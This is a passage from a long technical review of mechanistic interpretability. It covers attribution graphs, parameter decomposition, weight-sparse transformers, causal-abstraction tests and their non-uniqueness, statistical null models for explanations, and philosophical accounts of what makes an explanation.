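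The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs, and its edges are the contributions. The graph is far too large to read, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a more cautious one left 236.

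Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. For example, three features might be active on the word "Digital" in different contexts, but if the model is writing an acronym, all that matters is that the word begins with D, so the three can be grouped. Labelling and grouping make the graph readable, but also add the researcher's judgement to it.

### Testing the Dallas graph

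The Dallas graph has a path through Texas and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. It also has a path in which features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". This path joins the one through Texas at "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing them, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". These results would be expected if the model computes the state and the kind of answer separately. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other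 than a capital.

The researchers took the California features that replaced the Texas ones from a second graph, for the sentence about Oakland. That graph had the same structure, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". After the swap, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step account because the researchers supplied only the state, and the model itself produced the capital. Swaps to places that are not US states sometimes needed stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

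Some of the other agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer are guaranteed to respond as the graph predicts. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's answers.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the predictions on arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is roughly the right size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated size from last digit, but it didn't predict exactly how the digit would change.

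Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature (1 would be perfect agreement). Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

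Lindsey and colleagues' whole procedure, including the human interpretation, succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's researchers estimate that each graph takes a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. That is feasible for a few important cases but not for checking a model's everyday output.

### What the frozen parts hide

The graph shows what information the attention heads carry from one position to another. It treats the attention weights as given, so it doesn't show why the heads attended to those positions.

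Sometimes the reason the model attends to a particular word is the only interesting part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it omits the likely reason the model attended to that word, which is that it followed the previous "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed during their interventions, so those experiments couldn't reveal what the graphs omitted either.

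Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention patterns. A head's attention to a position depends on the dot product of a query and a key. Each is approximately a sum over features, so the dot product splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. For "Aunt Sally", an important pair might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". This adds complexity, because a hundred active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs for every head.

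Graphs can also fail for reasons unrelated to attention. When a user asked for password-stealing software in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also normally include only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Researchers found this by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of a Jordan prompt alone would have left out the suppressed features.

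### An explanation of the substitute

A more basic worry is that a substitute can produce the right outputs by the wrong method. The exclusive-or network counts how many of its inputs are 1 and corrects the count when both are. A transcoder could replace it with

ŷ = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The transcoder gives the correct output for all four inputs, so its error is zero. It also has no active features for the input (1, 1), where the original network has two active neurons, so a penalty on active features would favour it. But its features detect which input is larger, which nothing in the original does. The outputs differ only on inputs other than these four. For example, when a = 2 and b = 0, the original gives 0 and the transcoder gives 2.

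Šekrst and Geld argue on these grounds that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute, and applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful. They compare this to biologists using a model organism, such as a mouse, to draw conclusions about another species. They grant that the Dallas experiment partly answers the objection, because "Sacramento" came from Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, and a graph that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that didn't occur. But the features the researchers changed came from the CLT.

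The objection seems right for untested graphs and for most of the detail in tested ones. It is weaker against the claim that Claude uses the state to find the capital, because the experiment supports that claim even if the original model has no single part that corresponds to the CLT's "Texas".

CLTs may also favour paths with too few steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studied a small logical network whose true circuit was known. The CLT matched the network's outputs but turned computations with several steps into sums of one-step computations, so the intermediate steps disappeared. Ameisen and colleagues had warned of something similar in the Copenhagen example, where Copenhagen and Denmark features appeared to reinforce each other across layers but the CLT's graph hid this. If CLTs generally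 favour short paths, the two-step route through Texas becomes more credible, because the CLT found it despite this tendency, and the direct route from Dallas to Austin becomes less credible.

Other researchers have nevertheless taken up the method widely. Anthropic released tools for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that take both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators and checks the graphs by ablating one source at a time in the original model. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across generators.

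Another response is to drop the transcoder and trace circuits through the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did better than neurons on all their measures when the comparison kept only the strongly active neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Using neurons removes the doubt about whether the parts belong to the model, but it doesn't solve the problem of explaining attention.

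### Splitting up the weights

A model's weights and nonlinear functions carry out its computation, and activations are the results. Parameter decomposition therefore tries to split the weights into parts that each do one job. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduced a method that scales better, but both methods worked mainly on toy models.

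Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far its input lies along the direction v and writes that amount along the direction u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for computations that overlap in superposition. The pieces and a remainder always add up to the original weights. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter at each token. Training aims to minimize the number of pieces that matter while keeping the model's output nearly the same when the others are removed.

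A method that always removes all the "unimportant" parts together can discard parts that the network is using. When both inputs to the exclusive-or network are 1, its neurons contribute 2 and −2 to the output. Removing both leaves the output at 0, as if neither mattered, but removing only one changes it to −2 or 2. Stochastic parameter decomposition removes random amounts of each part to catch such cases. Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

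The decomposition was applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on general text. It split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces that were actually used, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12% of its training. That is similar to the 10% figure for the largest GPT-4 SAE, but the SAE replaced a single layer, while the decomposition covers all four. The comparison is only rough because the two models are so different.

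The decomposition has its clearest advantage in attention. Its parts often span several heads, which suits computations spread across heads, and transcoders for MLPs don't cover attention at all. On the MLPs alone, the decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the methods on matched objectives, although the transcoders did well mainly on the objective they had been trained for.

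In one case study, a model given "The princess lost" assigned "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her". They first switched off everything else, then repeated the search while also letting an adversary choose what to switch off.

| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the rest off | With random amounts of the rest removed | With the adversary choosing |
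|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces can be joined into a simple account, in which four carry the information that a princess is female to the next position and the other two detect the verb "lost" and signal that a pronoun may follow. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but more confidently than the complete model does, which is a warning sign. The adversary can also destroy the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six pieces are enough to produce the answer but leave out most of the computation behind it, including whatever suppresses other possible words. They did not try to interpret all 150 pieces.

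A similar search on "The prince lost" also found six pieces. Running the princess prompt with those pieces gave "his", which suggests the model treats male pronouns as the default unless something contradicts them. Such findings are useful even though the account is incomplete.

The decomposition withstands about 20 steps of the adversary's search fairly well but fails badly after 160. Complete resistance may not be desirable, since an adversary can combine harmless noise from many unused pieces into a large effect. Nobody knows how much resistance is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that their graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another but not the function that connects them. Nobody could compute the model's answer from these graphs alone, or from those that CLTs produce.

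### Training models with few connections

The other approach changes the model instead of the tools. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few numbers in the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept across many of them.

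The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with all other nodes fixed at their average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

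One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces one signal that indicates any opening quote, and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where that second signal determines which quote the model writes.

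The circuit for closing nested lists led to a more demanding test. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the text so far to estimate how deeply the current list is nested. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model made this mistake. So did ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

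The pruning step has the same flaw as the six-piece explanation of "her". In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on most tasks, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori then tested a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a male character and "when" after one about a female character. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

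Drori also found nodes that did different things in the complete and pruned models. In a different test, many pruned circuits chose a pronoun of the opposite gender to the second character. This worked on the examples used for pruning, where the two characters always had different genders. It failed when the genders were the same, though the complete model still got 81% of those examples right. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages, which Drori thinks may have given more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the pruning method but leave open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

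In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied that question without pruning for a task. They removed one MLP weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where the removal mattered, and tested the rule on new text. They found a reliable rule for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore seems to help, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short rule that passes this test. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

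The main obstacle to using sparse models in practice is the resources they require. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Each of their three example circuits took about a day of a researcher's work to interpret. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3.

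To learn about an ordinary model, researchers train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. Because the sparse model is a substitute for the ordinary one, researchers have to test its faithfulness in the same way as a transcoder's.

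## Can several different explanations fit the same model?

Testing explanations on the original model rules out many wrong ones but often leaves several that contradict each other. In networks small enough to search almost completely, researchers have found thousands of explanations that pass the standard tests.

### What it means for an algorithm to explain a network

Many researchers define a successful explanation through causal abstraction. This theory treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as sets of variables, each computed from others, that an experimenter can overwrite. The algorithm explains the network if there is a mapping between the two under which changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition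 roughly as

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

where τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm.

Researchers usually make the changes by activation patching, copying part of the state from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

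Suppose a network adds three numbers. A left-first algorithm computes s = a + b and then s + c, while a right-first algorithm computes t = b + c and then a + t. The two algorithms always give the same output, but we can distinguish them by intervening on their intermediate values. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 7). Replacing s with its source value, 9, gives 9 + 3 = 12. Replacing t with its source value, 12, gives 1 + 12 = 13.

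If the network's middle layer has one neuron for a + b and another for c, only the left-first algorithm fits that layer. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same state there, so the same change to that state must give the same output for both. The right-first algorithm predicts 13 for the first input and 14 for the second.

But suppose the middle layer copies a, b and c into three neurons, and the output neuron adds them all at once. If we treat the first two neurons as s and set them to their source values, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the left-first algorithm predicts. If we treat the last two as t, the output is 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, as the right-first algorithm predicts. Both algorithms predict the output correctly for every pair of inputs, so both have an IIA of 100%, although the network never computes either partial sum separately.

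An explanation can also agree with the model under interventions without being useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable, so researchers usually also require each variable to have its own part of the state.

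### An exhaustive search in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of the same network can pass as valid. In their main example, they tested two ways of searching for an explanation on a network trained to compute exclusive-or, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Circuit-first searches find a part of the network that reproduces the output and then work out what it computes. Algorithm-first searches start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network where interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts.

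For the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations and with the readings of the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 in total across the 85 circuits.

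In the algorithm-first search, they tested two of the 56 exclusive-or formulas that a network of this depth could implement. Both achieved perfect IIA and fit the network in a total of 159 different ways.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

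This means that circuit-first researchers can't tell which parts of a network matter, or what those parts compute, just by reproducing its output. The algorithm-first test is stricter because it includes interventions, but even if one algorithm scores perfectly, a rival might too. Researchers usually test only a few algorithms they thought of themselves, so they may never test the rival.

The totals include some uninteresting differences, since two circuits count as different if one has a single extra connection. They also omit some explanations, because Méloux and colleagues left out readings that span several neurons. Larger networks are impossible to search exhaustively, but the team found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

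### When two pathways give the same answer

Redundancy is one reason so many circuits pass the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that Méloux co-wrote, gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The output is still right if we keep only A or only B, so three circuits pass: A alone, B alone, and both together.

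Choosing the smallest circuit would discard the only complete one and leave a tie between A alone and B alone. Simplicity cannot break the tie because the two neurons are interchangeable. Interventions, however, can rule out both smaller circuits. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way.

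In this example we know which neurons to change. A language model may have backup pathways, like the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, that take over only in some contexts. Finding an intervention that exposes them is much harder.

More interventions don't help when the only evidence is a fit to recorded activations, as with the two perfect ways to rebuild (3, 4) from a dictionary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which explanations are allowed in such cases.

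### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

Whether an algorithm fits also depends on which mappings researchers allow between the algorithm and the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that looks at two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't find this algorithm by matching its variables to groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the space of a hidden layer.

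Using a rotation assumes that the network represents variables linearly. Causal abstraction doesn't require this, and the network may represent some variables nonlinearly, which is a reason to allow more flexible mappings. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if mappings are unrestricted, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it.

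The theorem has four other assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different states at every layer, which is almost always true of transformers in exact arithmetic. For each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The network must have enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

The proof relies on each input having its own state. A flexible mapping can therefore assign to that state the values the algorithm's variables would have on that input, even if the network doesn't compute them. An intervention then creates a new combination of values. The mapping only has to match this combination to some state that produces the output the algorithm predicts, and the assumptions guarantee that such a state exists.

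In experiments, flexible mappings could fit an algorithm even to networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as one in which John gives a drink to Mary. They tested an algorithm with one internal variable, the order in which the names appear, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear mapping, IIA reached 100% at every model size while the weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but its IIA was nearly perfect throughout training.

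The theorem shows that a mapping exists, but researchers may not be able to find it. In a small network for the pairs-of-objects task, one of three algorithms stayed at an IIA of about 50% with every kind of mapping, apparently because even the nonlinear mapping was too small.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear mappings, they may miss variables that the network represents non-linearly. If they allow any mapping, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score. They have no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

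### Restricting the mapping

The simplest reply is to keep the mapping linear unless there is a good reason not to. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear mappings roughly followed the model's ability as it learned the task, which is what we want from a test of what the model has learned. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable represented nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model.

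But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can produce false matches too. A parasite feature joins a direction that distinguishes two kinds of input to an unrelated direction that changes the output. For example, the researchers looked for a variable that makes a verb plural when the subject is a woman, which no competent model of English should have. They found one in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. Transplanting it from "The woman next to the counter" to "The man next to the counter" made "are" more likely and "is" less likely.

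This variable is too absurd to mislead anyone, but they also found a more plausible one in a model doing addition. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that represents whether to carry the one. Replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible mapping found one that worked well.

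The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the mapping used. The model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly needed them. Other parts of the model may have compensated, and the model may represent the carry in some other way. But the geometry was also suspicious, because the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned.

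Restricting the mapping helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Plain rotations were less effective at producing these false matches, but a second theorem in *Parasite Features* shows that rotations can still produce them under stricter conditions.

### Requiring the mapping to work on new inputs

A mapping that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs it has never seen. In the 2025 experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Its IIA on the new names was low, so requiring it to work for them would have prevented the false match. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best ways to study which algorithm a network implements.

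This is a strong reply to the theorem, whose proof relies on a mapping with perfect information about every state. It is weaker against parasite features, which passed tests on held-out inputs. The two directions that such a feature joins both exist in the model, so they are also there when it processes new sentences. Removing the feature, as in the addition experiment, tests something the original search didn't optimise for.

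### Accepting several explanations

Some researchers see no need for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Two accounts of a network might be equally acceptable if they both let people predict and control it.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose choosing, from competing explanations, the most concise one that lets a reader reconstruct what each part does, to within a chosen error. This would rule out many needlessly complicated explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks.

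Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they make the same predictions for everything someone plans to do with the model. If we only want to predict the adding network's total, it doesn't matter which partial sum we imagine. But an engineer who believed that neuron A alone produced the output in the two-pathway network would try to stop the output by removing A, and would fail.

### Readable features in random networks

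A method can also produce a convincing explanation of a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to pick out the tokens that activated each feature.

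For the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. For small models, the random versions did worse relative to the trained one. The labels worked little better than chance in a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared.

This can happen because a random network still starts with the same vector whenever it sees the same token, and its layers may preserve much of that structure. An SAE can then find a feature for the word "the". The label "the word 'the'" will be accurate, but the feature doesn't show what the model learned in training.

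Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random versions they still responded to only one or a few. SAEs may therefore find more in trained models than in random ones, but the study shows that a high average score for the labels isn't evidence that they do.

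### Explanations as statistical estimates

The dead salmon in the position paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

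*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The score of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where q is a question, such as what happens to the output if an activation changes, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations have the same lowest score, researchers should report all of them.

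To guard against false positives, researchers would also apply the same method to a set of null models, in which the proposed mechanism is absent. With B null models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where a better score now means a better fit. A small p means that the method rarely does this well when there is no such mechanism. Even 20 null models are enough for a p-value of about 0.048.

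The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. At every layer, the probes predicted with well above chance accuracy whether film reviews were positive, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and probes on the final trained layers did significantly better than those on the random ones. Training had therefore added some geographical structure, but a comparison with guessing would have overstated how much the layers added, because some was already in the word vectors.

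According to the paper, many improvements in methods, such as random baselines for probes, are already statistical corrections introduced case by case. This is its answer to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. Someone who believes that each network has one true algorithm also needs evidence that distinguishes it from other explanations. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

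### Testing one claim in practice

Suppose researchers claim that one part of a model's internal state represents which US state a city is in, and that the model uses this part to name the state's capital. They find the part using one set of cities, then test the claim on 200 pairs of new cities. In each test, they copy the part from a prompt about one city into a prompt about the other and check whether the model names the capital of the first city's state. This works for 140 pairs (the numbers in this example are invented).

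A good control keeps the trained model but shuffles the capitals among the states, so that a part transplanted from a prompt about Houston should now produce "Columbus". The researchers then repeat the whole search and test. Since no competent model would follow the shuffled rules, any success beyond chance would show how well the search can join unrelated directions, as it did with parasite features. A copy of the model with random weights would be a poor null model because it couldn't name capitals at all, so beating it with a simple mapping would prove little.

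If they shuffle the capitals 99 times and the best result is 50 successes out of 200, then p = 1/100, or 0.01. They could report that transplanting the part produced the matching capital for 70% of new pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64 to 76%, compared with at most 25% for shuffled capitals. The interval comes from

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200)

and should be wider if cities in the same state tend to give the same result.

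The interval describes how often the intervention works on prompts of this kind. It doesn't mean the explanation has a 70% chance of being true. Another part of the state might work just as well, and the researchers would look for one by repeating the original search from different random starting points and reporting every part that passes.

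## What must an explanation of behaviour contain beyond a description of the state?

A researcher who finds "Texas" in a model's state at the end of the Dallas prompt has described the state, perhaps correctly. Whether this explains the answer "Austin" depends on what an explanation is. Philosophers of science have argued over this for decades, mostly using examples about planets, nerve cells and medicines. Their accounts disagree in places, but each requires something that a description of a state doesn't contain.

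### What would have happened otherwise

On James Woodward's 2003 interventionist account of explanation, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, where an intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation on this account needs a true causal generalisation, E = f(C), and the actual value of C, which together imply the actual value of E. The generalisation must also give the values E would have had if C had been different, and so answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

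This last condition rules out irrelevant facts that happen to predict correctly. A man who takes birth control pills won't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either. "Texas" would be just as irrelevant in a model that had memorised "Austin" as the ending of the sentence.

A description of the state gives the value of C but leaves out f. Anyone who has the weights can change any number in the state and run the remaining layers to see what happens. But if the best explanation is the one that answers the most questions about the effects of such changes, then a printout of the weights is the best explanation of any model, even though nobody understands it. Critics of Woodward have raised this as a general problem, arguing that his account always favours the lowest-level explanation. An explanation of a network must therefore also be intelligible,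 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists among the norms of mechanistic explanation.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Most philosophers in this tradition now define a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* contrasts descriptions of mechanisms with models that only reproduce what a system does. Ptolemy's system of circles predicts where the planets will appear in the sky, and Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, but neither explains why.

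An explanation must also describe the mechanism that actually produces the behaviour, not just one that could. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, for example, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver distinguishes "how-possibly" models, which are conjectures about how a mechanism might work, from "how-actually" models, which describe the real parts and what they do. The transcoder computes exclusive-or by comparing its two inputs, while the network counts them, so the transcoder is at best a how-possibly model of the network.

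Craver also warns about filler terms such as "encode", "represent" and "process". They are harmless as placeholders for work still to come, but they create an illusion of understanding when people forget that they are placeholders. Interpretability research relies heavily on these words. For example, "Layer 20 encodes harmful intent" doesn't specify what wrote the information there, what reads it or what happens as a result.

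Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define "represent" more precisely, using three criteria from earlier work by Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, and the model must use that information. It must also be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property, by patching in a state from another input so that the model treats the current input as having a property it lacks. The California swap comes close to meeting the last criterion, since it made Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about Dallas as if the city were in California.

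Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Craver counts Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations for the nerve impulse as only a sketch, because they didn't specify how the channels in the cell membrane open and close. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Craver and Kaplan have since clarified that a model that explains how something works must reveal at least some of the mechanism, but that adding detail doesn't always make it better.

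### Levels of description and kinds of question

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it represents the numbers in some form, such as decimal digits, and follows steps such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out those steps.

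A list of activations belongs to the lowest level. Labelling the activations with features moves the description to the middle level, but it gives only half of that level, the representation without the algorithm, and omits the problem the algorithm solves. For deception, He and colleagues would ask what counts as lying for a model and when it lies, how it combines a representation of the truth with an intention to deceive, and which components do this. They found that most research had addressed only the last kind of question.

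On the pragmatic view, what counts as an explanation depends on the question. In Bas van Fraassen's 1980 version, a why-question always has a contrast, usually unspoken. "Why did the model answer Austin?" can mean "why Austin rather than Sacramento?", and the answer is that the model had identified the state as Texas. It can also mean "why Austin rather than Houston?", and then the answer involves the word "capital" in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues' experiments support both answers. Replacing the Texas features with another state's changed which capital the model named, and inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it name something other than a capital. A description of the model's internal state would list both groups of features without showing which one answers the question.

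Explanation can depend on context without being a matter of taste. Craver holds that context determines what we want to explain and in how much detail, but that whether a given fact is relevant to it is then objective. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, use the label "thorough-going pragmatic" only for theories in which explanation still depends on context after the context has been spelled out. The Dallas case doesn't support such a theory, because an experiment can settle the matter once someone has written down the contrast.

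### Plausible and faithful explanations

People can easily accept an explanation that has nothing to do with how a model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might be better off with no explanation than with a convincing but unfaithful one.

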